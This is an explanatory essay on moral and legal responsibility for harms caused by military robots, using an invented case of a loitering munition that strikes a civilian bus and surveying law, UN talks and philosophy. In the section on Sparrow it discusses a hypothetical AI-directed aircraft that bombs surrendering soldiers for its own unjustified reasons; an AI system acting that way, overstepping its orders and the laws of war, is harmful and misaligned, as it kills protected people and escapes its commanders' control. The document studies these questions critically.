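# Designing military robots so that the army using them can take moral responsibility

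## The problem and the terms it needs

A military robot is a machine that armed forces use and that does part of its task without direct human operation. The term covers remotely piloted aircraft, ship's guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles, and drones that search for a target by themselves. When such a machine kills people it should not have killed, somebody has to answer for it. Legal responsibility generally falls on the army that deployed the machine, or on that army's state. Whether the army can also take moral responsibility for the deaths is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how engineers built the machine.

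In an invented case, an army wants to destroy the radar vehicles that guide its enemy's air defences. A commander approves the use of a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator draws a box on a digital map around about twenty square kilometres of farmland, picks "radar vehicle" from a list of target types, sets a time limit of two hours and launches. Forty minutes later the onboard software matches a long, high vehicle to its model of a radar vehicle, and the munition dives. The vehicle is a civilian bus, and the passengers die. The commander never ordered an attack on a bus, the operator never saw the bus, and the engineers who wrote the software did not mean it to hit one.

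The story leaves open why the software went wrong. Perhaps nobody had tested it on buses with luggage on the roof. Perhaps the manufacturer had, and kept the results to itself. Or perhaps the army had the results on file, but they never reached the operator. The moral verdict on the army depends on which of these happened, even though the wreck and, in all likelihood, the claim for compensation against the state would be the same.

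### Robots, weapons and advice

Military robots differ widely in how much they do by themselves. Under remote control, a human makes the decisions from a distance. For example, a pilot at a ground station flies a drone by its video picture, chooses the target and releases the missile. Even this drone counts as a robot because it usually holds its own height and course. Partial automation gives some tasks to the machine and leaves others with people. An armed ground vehicle may drive itself to a map coordinate by satellite navigation but fire only when an operator pulls the trigger. The munition in the bus case is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

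A United Nations group of governmental experts gave much the same description in its September 2026 report, but states have long disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous. France has used a narrow definition, under which a weapon is fully autonomous only if it can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. The munition over the farmland could not do this, so it would fall outside that definition even though it selected the bus with no human watching.

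Autonomy in the wider sense is decades old. Müller's examples in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* include the automated radar-guided guns that have defended ships since the 1970s. He also describes a division of labour in which a human gives the initial command to attack and the robot then has a degree of "choice" in what it does. This fits the bus case well, since the commander and operator set the area, the hours and the kind of target, and the software selected the particular vehicle.

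The word "autonomy" can hide that division. Noorman and Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, argue that people apply the word to robots as a metaphor and then treat the robot's autonomy as a black box. They argue that the questions about responsibility change once we look at how the people involved understand autonomy and build it. In the bus case, for instance, "the drone decided" leaves out whoever chose the list of target types and whoever decided that a match needed no second look from a person.

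Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role instead. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person triggers the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself, but a person supervises and can stop the attack. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop, but accepts that some weapons with a human on the loop may be permissible under restrictive conditions. In the bus case as described, the human is out of the loop. A video link and an abort button would put the operator on the loop, provided the operator was still alert enough to press the button after watching farmland for forty minutes.

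A decision support system advises a human, for example by proposing or ranking targets, but does not fire weapons itself. Had the army used one against the radar vehicles, the software might have drawn a red frame around the bus on a screen, with the label "radar vehicle, 94 per cent", and an officer would have ordered the strike. The officer would formally have made the decision, but how much of a decision it was would depend on whether the officer could tell why the software had framed the bus and what the 94 per cent was a percentage of. Software that only gives advice may therefore leave its user with little real control over a strike, so the question of responsibility also arises for systems that are not autonomous.

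### Legal and moral responsibility

A party is legally responsible for a harm if the law requires it to answer for that harm through punishment, compensation or another remedy. A party can be legally responsible without having done anything blameworthy. For example, an employer may owe damages for an employee's carelessness even if it chose and supervised that employee well.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. Philosophers usually hold that it has two conditions. The control condition is that the agent could have influenced whether the outcome happened. The knowledge condition is that the agent knew, or should have known, what the action would or might bring about. "Should have known" matters a good deal in war, because a commander who never opens the test report on a munition can still be blamed for what the munition does.

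Taking moral responsibility is something an agent does, and it goes beyond deserving blame. An army takes moral responsibility for the strike on the bus if it acknowledges the deaths as its own to answer for, explains them, makes amends and changes what led to them. An army that pays the families and says nothing may have met its legal duty in full without taking moral responsibility. Another army may sincerely want to explain the strike, but nobody, including its own technicians, can establish why the munition dived at that vehicle. This army is no less liable than the first, but it cannot complete the explanation or be confident that it has fixed the right thing.

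### The argument for designing for responsibility

This last predicament is the subject of a short conference abstract by three researchers linked to Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences. Harbers, Baar and Peeters (2014), in *Designing for responsibility*, approach the question "who is responsible?" as engineers, and look for the solution in the design of the robots. Their argument has five steps:

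1. Legally, the army that deploys a military robot is responsible for the robot's behaviour, rather than the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot.
2. It does not follow that the army is in a position to take moral responsibility.
3. The way people design a technology affects moral responsibility.
4. A gap between legal and moral responsibility is undesirable.
5. Designers should therefore build military robots in such a way that the army is in a position to take moral responsibility for what they do.

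Harbers and colleagues give three examples for the third step. The first is an ordinary gun, whose design they say supports moral responsibility. Most people will agree that in principle the person who fires it should answer for the shot, rather than the manufacturer or the gun. The other two are designs that hinder moral responsibility: a decision support system that its user cannot understand and a weapon that may fire accidentally.

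The abstract does not explain the mechanism, but the two conditions above supply one. A working gun fires when the shooter pulls the trigger and sends the bullet roughly where the barrel points, so the shooter has both control and knowledge. An officer who follows an incomprehensible system still has control, in the sense that he can give or withhold the order, but he does not know enough about what he is ordering. The user of the accident-prone weapon mainly lacks control, since it can fire when nobody has chosen to fire it.

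Harbers and colleagues write that "acting" responsibly is harder with such equipment, and conclude that the equipment hinders moral responsibility. This step is weak, because acting responsibly is different from being morally responsible. Suppose a soldier knows that his rifle sometimes goes off by itself and carries it, loaded, into a crowded market. The rifle makes it hard for him to behave responsibly there, but if it fires he is plainly to blame, because he knew about the fault. Bad design can therefore leave an army fully to blame for deploying the equipment while depriving it of control over the particular shot. The argument works best as a claim about the particular shot, or the particular bus, and about what the army can afterwards explain and correct.

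The first and fourth steps are assertions. The first summarizes a large body of law in one sentence. The fourth is that the gap is undesired, but the abstract does not say what harm the gap does or give the reasons needed to support this step. The fifth step does not follow from the other four alone, because one could also narrow the gap through law, by making the manufacturer liable for defects that it concealed, or avoid the gap by not using the munition. To conclude that the robot should be designed differently, one has to add that design is an effective way to close the gap, and that it is preferable to these alternatives or at least needed alongside them.

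Harbers and colleagues support their claim that design matters morally with Value Sensitive Design, a method that treats moral values as design requirements from the start. Van den Hoven, in *Values, Design and Information Technology*, describes it as a way of doing ethics that aims to make moral values part of technological research, development and production, on the assumption that people can impart their values to the things they make. TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, teaches the method as repeated rounds of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, with autonomous weapons as one of the case studies. If the munition were designed this way, the army's need to explain a strike would be listed as a requirement alongside range and weight before anyone wrote the targeting software.

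Adherents of the method apply it to institutions as well as to hardware and code. At a conference in The Hague in the same week as the abstract, van den Hoven urged his audience to think about "processes, organizations and institutions" that help people in particular roles to behave responsibly, according to the Bassetti Foundation, which works on responsible innovation. Boshuijzen-van Burken, in a 2023 primer on using Value Sensitive Design for autonomous defence systems, likewise includes social structures among the things to be designed, and points out that states heavily regulate military development and acquisition. In the bus case, if the test results were in a file that the operator never saw, a rule that such files be shown to operators would have helped more than better software. The 2014 argument covers only the design of the robot, which in that version of the case is the wrong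 place to look for a remedy, or at least not the only right one.

The subtitle of *Designing for responsibility* refers to "five desiderata of military robots", meaning five qualities that one would want such robots to have. The published abstract does not list them. Its examples suggest that users should be able to understand the system and that weapons should not fire by accident, but Harbers and colleagues do not say whether either is among the five, and they give no hint of the others.

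In a companion abstract published the same day, *Responsible innovation, development, and deployment of automated technology*, the same three researchers (Peeters, Baar and Harbers, 2014) argue that it is hardly possible to discuss the dangers of automated technology in general, because each system performs specific tasks in an often narrow context. They too want designers to support responsible use from an early stage through deployment. The premise about narrow systems describes the technology of 2014 and holds less well for software that handles many kinds of task, but their advice does not depend on it. The munition in the bus case flies, navigates, searches, classifies and attacks. The army might have good reason to trust it with the first three tasks but very little reason to trust its classification of a bus with a loaded roof rack.

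General impressions of a robot's autonomy are a weak substitute for this kind of inspection. Harbers, Peeters and Neerincx (2017), in *Perceived Autonomy of Robots*, asked firefighters to rate the autonomy of search and rescue robots of different shapes in different situations. Disobedience, a complex task and physical distance from the operator could all make a robot seem more autonomous. The study didn't involve weapons or soldiers, but distance could mislead people about military robots too, because a remotely piloted drone can be a continent away from the pilot who makes every decision to fire.

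### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Harbers and colleagues want designers to close the legal-moral gap, in which the army is legally responsible for a robot's behaviour but not in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons more often discuss the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody is morally responsible for what an autonomous machine did, which Robert Sparrow defended in 2007. That claim covers everyone, including the commander, the operator, the programmer, the manufacturer and the machine, whereas the legal-moral gap concerns only the army.

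In one version of the bus case, the manufacturer knew that the software confused buses with radar vehicles and hid the results. The state owes compensation, but the army could not reasonably have foreseen the error and cannot explain it while the manufacturer stays silent. This is a legal-moral gap but not a responsibility gap, because the people who hid the results are to blame. In another version, everyone tested with care, and the error arose from a combination of light, dust and luggage that no one could have anticipated. People who believe in responsibility gaps will say that this is one. Others may answer that the commander is responsible because he accepted a risk of this general kind when he approved the launch.

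Arguments against the responsibility gap therefore do not show that there is no legal-moral gap. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) examines who is responsible when such a robot does what would normally count as a war crime, and holds that responsibility typically still lies with military commanders, even if the robot acted autonomously. If this is right, there is usually someone to blame for what happened to the bus. But the army may still be unable to find out why the munition dived, tell the families, or stop the next one from doing the same.

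The two gaps also have different causes. The responsibility gap, if it exists, comes from the machine's autonomy. Those who argue that it exists point to behaviour that no human could sufficiently control or predict. The legal-moral gap can arise without any autonomy. Software that only ranks targets may create it if the officer cannot understand how the ranking was made, and so may a rifle with a defective safety catch if nobody has told the army about the defect.

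## Why the law holds the deploying army responsible

*Designing for responsibility* assumes that the deploying army is legally responsible. A lawyer for the families of the bus passengers would need much more than that premise, because several branches of law apply to the strike and each has its own conditions. International law holds the state responsible for what its soldiers do. Criminal law can hold the commander and the operator personally liable, but generally only if they had a guilty state of mind. A claim over a defective product would be brought against the manufacturer.

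### The state and its soldiers

In international law an army is an organ of its state, like a ministry or a court, so strictly speaking the responsible party is the state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in a set of articles it completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as a statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

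In the bus case, the launch is easy to attribute to the state. Article 4 attributes the conduct of any state organ to the state, and Article 7 does so even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The commander approved the launch and the operator carried it out, both as members of the armed forces, so the launch was an act of the state. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, leads to the same result. Under its Article 91, a party to a conflict that violates the treaty rules must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

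The munition is not a person, and neither rule requires it to be one. The human act is the launch, and the dive at the bus forty minutes later is an effect of it. A state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the drone made the decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December working draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, likewise states that the laws of war place obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

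The families also do not have to identify an individual at fault. Suppose the army's test office wrote a careful report on the munition, the procurement office summarized it badly, and the training school left the summary out of the operator's course. Each lapse is small and perhaps forgivable, but all three offices belong to the state, which is responsible for the combined result. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence. Whether anyone's state of mind matters depends on the obligation the state is said to have breached.

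A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation. This can include compensation and what lawyers call satisfaction, which means acknowledging the breach, expressing regret or formally apologising. If the circumstances require it, the state must also offer guarantees that the wrong will not happen again. Such a guarantee is worth very little if the state does not know why the munition dived at the bus.

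### When a mistake is not a breach

Attribution establishes whose act the strike was. The families must also show that the strike broke a rule, which is harder than one might expect given that it wrecked a civilian bus.

Additional Protocol I forbids armies to make civilians or civilian objects the object of attack. Lawyers still disagree about whether an attack made by mistake breaks this rule. Many military lawyers read it as a rule about what the attacker is aiming at, so an attacker who honestly and reasonably mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle has not violated it. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and other states have made similar declarations. On a stricter reading, a state breaches the rule whenever its forces direct an attack at something that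 is in fact civilian, and the mistake matters only when a court considers punishing individuals.

Even under the lenient reading, a state that attacks civilians by mistake can breach the duty of precaution without breaching the ban on attacking civilians. Under Article 57 of the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not.

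Autonomous weapons fit awkwardly into this scheme. A mistake of fact is a false belief, and the operator in the bus case had no belief about the bus because he never saw it. He believed that the software would pick out radar vehicles and leave everything else alone. A court would therefore have to ask whether the earlier decision to rely on this software, over this farmland, for two hours with nobody watching, was reasonable, rather than whether a reasonable soldier could have mistaken the bus for a radar vehicle.

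The answer depends on the version of the story. If the army had the bad test results on file, its defence is poor, because reading its own files was an easily feasible precaution. If nobody had tested the munition on buses with luggage on the roof, the outcome depends on how much testing was reasonable to expect before a launch over an inhabited area. If the manufacturer hid the results, the state has a reasonable argument that it breached nothing, because the commander made every check he could. In that last version, the state's duty to compensate the families is less certain than it first appeared. The abstract's premise correctly identifies whose conduct the strike was, but it does not guarantee that the state owes compensation.

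### The commander and the operator

A state can also breach the law without any of its soldiers committing a crime. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. In April 2016 US Central Command published its investigation, which found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. Central Command did not regard these failures as war crimes, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The armed forces disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges.

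The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is based on a similar distinction. The court tries only human beings, so it could not try the munition or the company that made it. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The war crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack against them.

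A commander who launched the munition over a road he knew carried only buses could be guilty in the usual way, with the software as his instrument. The commander in the story wanted to destroy radar vehicles. At most he knew that the software might go wrong, which is not the same as being aware that it would. In 2009, judges of the court held in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, that Article 30 requires virtual certainty and does not cover recklessness, which is the conscious taking of an unjustified risk.

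This standard gives strange results for a weapon with a known error rate. Suppose tests show that the munition chooses a wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of launches. On any one launch, the commander can truthfully say that he did not expect it to hit a bus. But if errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 launches is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The officer who approves the whole campaign can therefore be nearly certain that it will include a wrong strike. This probably would not help a prosecutor, who would normally have to charge somebody with a particular attack.

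Other courts have applied a lower standard. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National law often includes lesser offences as well, such as negligent homicide or dereliction of duty. The operator who skipped the munition's manual may therefore be guilty of an offence under national law even if the International Criminal Court would never try him.

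Command responsibility might close this gap, because it can make a superior guilty without any intent of his own. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power. "Should have known" is much easier for a prosecutor to prove than virtual certainty.

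But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and the munition has not committed one because it has no intent or knowledge. The commander's duties under Article 28 also make little sense for a munition. He must prevent or repress his subordinates' crimes or refer the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution, and nobody can prosecute a munition. The doctrine still applies to people between the commander and the munition. If the operator had deliberately drawn his box around a village, a commander who should have known and did nothing could be liable, but in the bus case the operator committed no such crime.

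Neha Jain, a scholar of international criminal law, looked for ways around these obstacles in *Autonomous weapons systems: new frameworks for individual responsibility* (2016). One is to accept recklessness as sufficient, so that a commander who knows of a serious risk and launches the weapon anyway can be guilty of the resulting harm. Another is to accept negligence, which would also cover a commander who did not know of the risk but should have. Command responsibility can serve as a model for this because it already contains a "should have known" standard, even though a machine is not a criminal subordinate.

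A recklessness standard would work well if the army had the test results on file and the commander had read them. A negligence standard would also cover a commander who never opened the file. But under that standard a careless officer would be convicted of the same kind of crime as one who murders civilians on purpose, which many criminal lawyers find hard to accept. Whether carelessness deserves that much blame is a moral question as well as a legal one. Negligence also requires that a reasonable commander could have foreseen the error. If the manufacturer had hidden the results, or the officer could not understand the software's output, the defence would argue that he could not have foreseen it. How the weapon was built therefore affects what a court can prove about the person who used it.

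### Designers and manufacturers

The engineers who wrote the targeting software are unlikely to be prosecuted. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and engineers who write careless code have no such purpose. A civil claim against their employer seems more likely to succeed.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defect in its product causes. In many countries the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect may be in the design, in the making of the particular item or in the lack of a proper warning. On ordinary principles, a company that knew its software confused buses with radar vehicles and sold it without warning buyers would face a serious risk of liability.

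Ordinary principles do not always apply to weapons, however. In the United States the leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed: it opened outwards, so the pressure of the water held it shut. A jury awarded him 725,000 dollars. An appeals court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, accepted that military contractors have a defence against such claims if they meet three conditions:

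1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading off safety against combat effectiveness, and that the government should decide how to balance them. If juries could second-guess that decision by holding the contractor liable, the contractor would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. He justified the warning requirement by arguing that, without it, immunity would give manufacturers a reason to withhold warnings.

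This defence draws a sensible line in the bus case. If the army had specified the munition's accuracy and knew its weaknesses, the decision to accept them was the army's. The manufacturer that hid its test results fails the third condition and loses the defence. The first condition is harder to apply to software than to a hatch, because a government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody writes precise specifications for how a trained image classifier will react to luggage on a roof. If the government specified only a success rate and the company chose the training data, it is not obvious whose design choice led to the error.

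The families would face another obstacle. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. American law bars claims against the government arising from combatant activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. It reasoned that a state at war owes no duty of reasonable care to those against whom it directs force, even by mistake. Under that reasoning, it would not matter whether the manufacturer had met the conditions in *Boyle*.

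Outside the United States, families also have difficulty getting their claims heard in court. If they sue at home, the deploying state can usually plead immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld for Germany in 2012 even against claims over Second World War atrocities. If they sue in the deploying state's courts, national law may bar the claim. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz that a German colonel had ordered, because it held that the German law of official liability does not cover military operations abroad. The families' own government can take up the matter with the deploying state if it wishes to and has any influence there. Many of these families receive nothing, or a payment that the army makes without admitting liability.

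The abstract is mostly right that the law does not hold the designer or the manufacturer responsible, but this is partly because legislatures and courts have chosen to shield them. Those choices could change. Where *Koohi* is good law, making a manufacturer liable for defects it concealed would require a different rule on wartime claims, but not a new theory of responsibility.

### Payment without proof of fault

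In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a remedy that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. She observes that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down a passenger jet, although no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Her remedy borrows from tort law, the branch of civil law that covers compensation for injuries. She compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people without anyone intending it and modern tort law developed in response. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which the state is responsible, whether or not any person is guilty of a crime.

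This version still requires a violation, so if a reasonable mistake is not a breach, the state could escape the war tort by the same argument that lets it escape ordinary state responsibility. In a later article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts in armed conflict. The families of the bus passengers would then need to prove that the munition killed their relatives and whose munition it was, without having to argue about what the commander believed or could have read.

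States have accepted liability of this kind elsewhere. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for the damage it does on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed under the convention, among other grounds, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. But a state that expects to fight has reason to refuse open-ended liability for war damage, which is far more common than damage from falling satellites and, unlike it, can be deliberate.

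The proposal would also widen the legal-moral gap, which Harbers and colleagues regard as undesirable, because it would make the state liable even when nobody in the army can explain what happened. Having to pay for each wrongly chosen target gives an army a financial reason to buy better munitions, but the payments can also become a routine expense that the army budgets for and stops thinking about. The proposal would still be a great improvement for the families, and it seems wrong to make them wait until engineers have closed the gap.

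### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Unlike the rules discussed so far, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before any harm occurs. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own regulations.

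The reviewers can test whether a rifle shoots where the user points it and whether its bullet causes unnecessary suffering. To review the munition in the bus case, they would have to know how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for radar vehicles, in what light and on what roads, and whether the operator's box and time limit keep the risk acceptable. They might conclude that the munition is lawful over open desert and unlawful over farmland with a bus route. That conclusion would help only if it reached the operator and the manufacturer had given the reviewers honest data. If engineers later retrain the software on new images, the deployed weapon may differ from the one the lawyers reviewed.

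The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft addressed several of these problems. It called for new reviews when a modification significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, for tests that include realistic simulations, and for training for operators and commanders. States would still exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

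The main weakness of Article 36 is that every state examines its own weapons. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews and provides no inspector to read them, and only a minority of its parties are known to have a regular review procedure. Some states also want to keep the duty from growing. Before the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own existing obligations. Its delegate also said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

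### The Geneva talks after November 2026

The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. States have debated for more than a decade whether to add special rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

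The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explained. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

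The conference agreed that the expert group will spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. In September, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how humans control autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

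The latest text that all parties have accepted is the expert group's final report of 4 September 2026. It is not binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The chair, in a statement in the United Nations transcript on how the report describes autonomous weapons, distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have identified themselves and a category of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category, such as "radar vehicle", still counts as autonomous.

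In a draft from December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft says states must ensure individual accountability by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They must also have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. This draft has the fullest wording on accountability, but the group later revised it several times. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report.

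A passage in the same part of the draft comes close to the argument of *Designing for responsibility*. It says that states should provide understandable interfaces between human and machine, along with guidance and training, to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The draft uses "should" for these measures but "must" for the duties to investigate and to ensure individual accountability. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the passage but insisted that accountability is only possible if humans have meaningful control over the weapon.

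The final version dropped much of the draft's language about design. At the September session, a delegate in a United Nations transcript was still praising the draft's provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains none of these words and no longer mentions explainability, design or development. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate made a similar complaint in the United Nations transcript, saying that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

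In the same transcript, the group's chair told states that the report still includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could meet much of that requirement by testing the munition thoroughly before the launch. Traceability concerns whether investigators can later reconstruct from the weapon's records why it dived at a particular vehicle. Without such records, the army may know that its munition errs in 2 per cent of launches but be unable to explain this error to the families.

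## What makes someone morally responsible for a killing by a robot

A complete flight record might show investigators that the luggage on the roof gave the bus the outline of a folded radar mast. They would then know why the munition dived, but not whether anyone deserves blame. Oimann's survey of the philosophical debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), argues that writers who hope to settle responsibility by tracing every decision confuse responsibility with causation. In an ordinary army, a general's order passes through many people before anyone fires, and this does not by itself relieve the general of responsibility.

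### Control, knowledge and earlier fault

Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame for an action only if it originates in them and they are aware of what they are doing, as the computer scientist Hellström recounts in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012). Royakkers and Olsthoorn describe the same two conditions as deciding freely and deciding knowingly. An operator forced at gunpoint to launch a drone does not decide freely, even though he presses the button himself. Ignorance excuses people only if they made a reasonable effort to avoid it.

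If we applied the two conditions only at the moment of the harm, they would excuse some people who deserve blame. Suppose a man drinks a bottle of wine, drives home and falls asleep at the wheel. When the car leaves the road, he has no control over it and doesn't know what is happening. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace his responsibility for the crash back to an earlier choice that met both conditions. Tracing works only if the earlier choice was his own and he could foresee roughly where it might lead. If someone had secretly given him a sedative instead, he would have no earlier fault to answer for.

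According to *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019), tracing theorists use the term "benighting action". The term fits an officer who leaves a test report unopened, since he keeps himself ignorant. Tracing also matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles. A rifleman can change his mind until he pulls the trigger, but once the munition in the bus case is in the air, every human choice that affects the outcome has already been made.

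### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

In 2004, Andreas Matthias became the first to use the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines. He argued that a machine that continues to learn after it leaves the factory can change the rules by which it works, so nobody has enough control over its behaviour to be responsible for it. One example, which Royakkers and Olsthoorn take from him, is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images.

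Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this thought to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He stipulates that this is no targeting error. The system has full knowledge of the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but the reasons do not justify it. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge here, and his argument can be set out in seven steps:

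1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can, as a rule, justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are its programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, or if it made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
4. The commanding officer is not responsible, because his orders influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it.
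5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible.
7. Therefore it is wrong to deploy the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He adds that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. The words "as a rule" are there because he accepts that accidents happen in any war. He objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

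An army could decree that the commanding officer will take the blame for a robot's killings, so that someone is held responsible. Sparrow objects that this is unfair to the officer, who may then be punished for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that such weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

Sparrow is less clear about which weapons he means. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do, he concedes that using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines whose choices are in some stronger sense their own. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.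 But he does not explain what it takes for a machine to choose in this sense, and admits that the matter "must remain somewhat mysterious".

The munition in the bus case seems much closer to the shell than to the child. It compares shapes with a model of a radar vehicle, and it has no aims that could compete with the commander's. The argument would better fit a future robot that was ordered to "secure that hill" and worked out for itself whom to attack. So Sparrow could consistently hold that the commander is responsible for the bus and still reject more capable weapons. But he also writes that the capacity to choose their own targets sets autonomous weapons apart, and the munition has that capacity to a modest degree.

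### The programmers

Sparrow's first reason for excusing the programmers is that they may have warned the buyer, in which case whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. Royakkers and Olsthoorn answer that designers have at least a moral duty to make weapons that meet ethical and legal conditions, and that fielding a weapon known to confuse civilians with soldiers may be an unacceptable risk even after a warning. This seems right, because a warning gives the buyer a share of the blame without necessarily removing all of the seller's. Oimann and Hellström both point out that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves.

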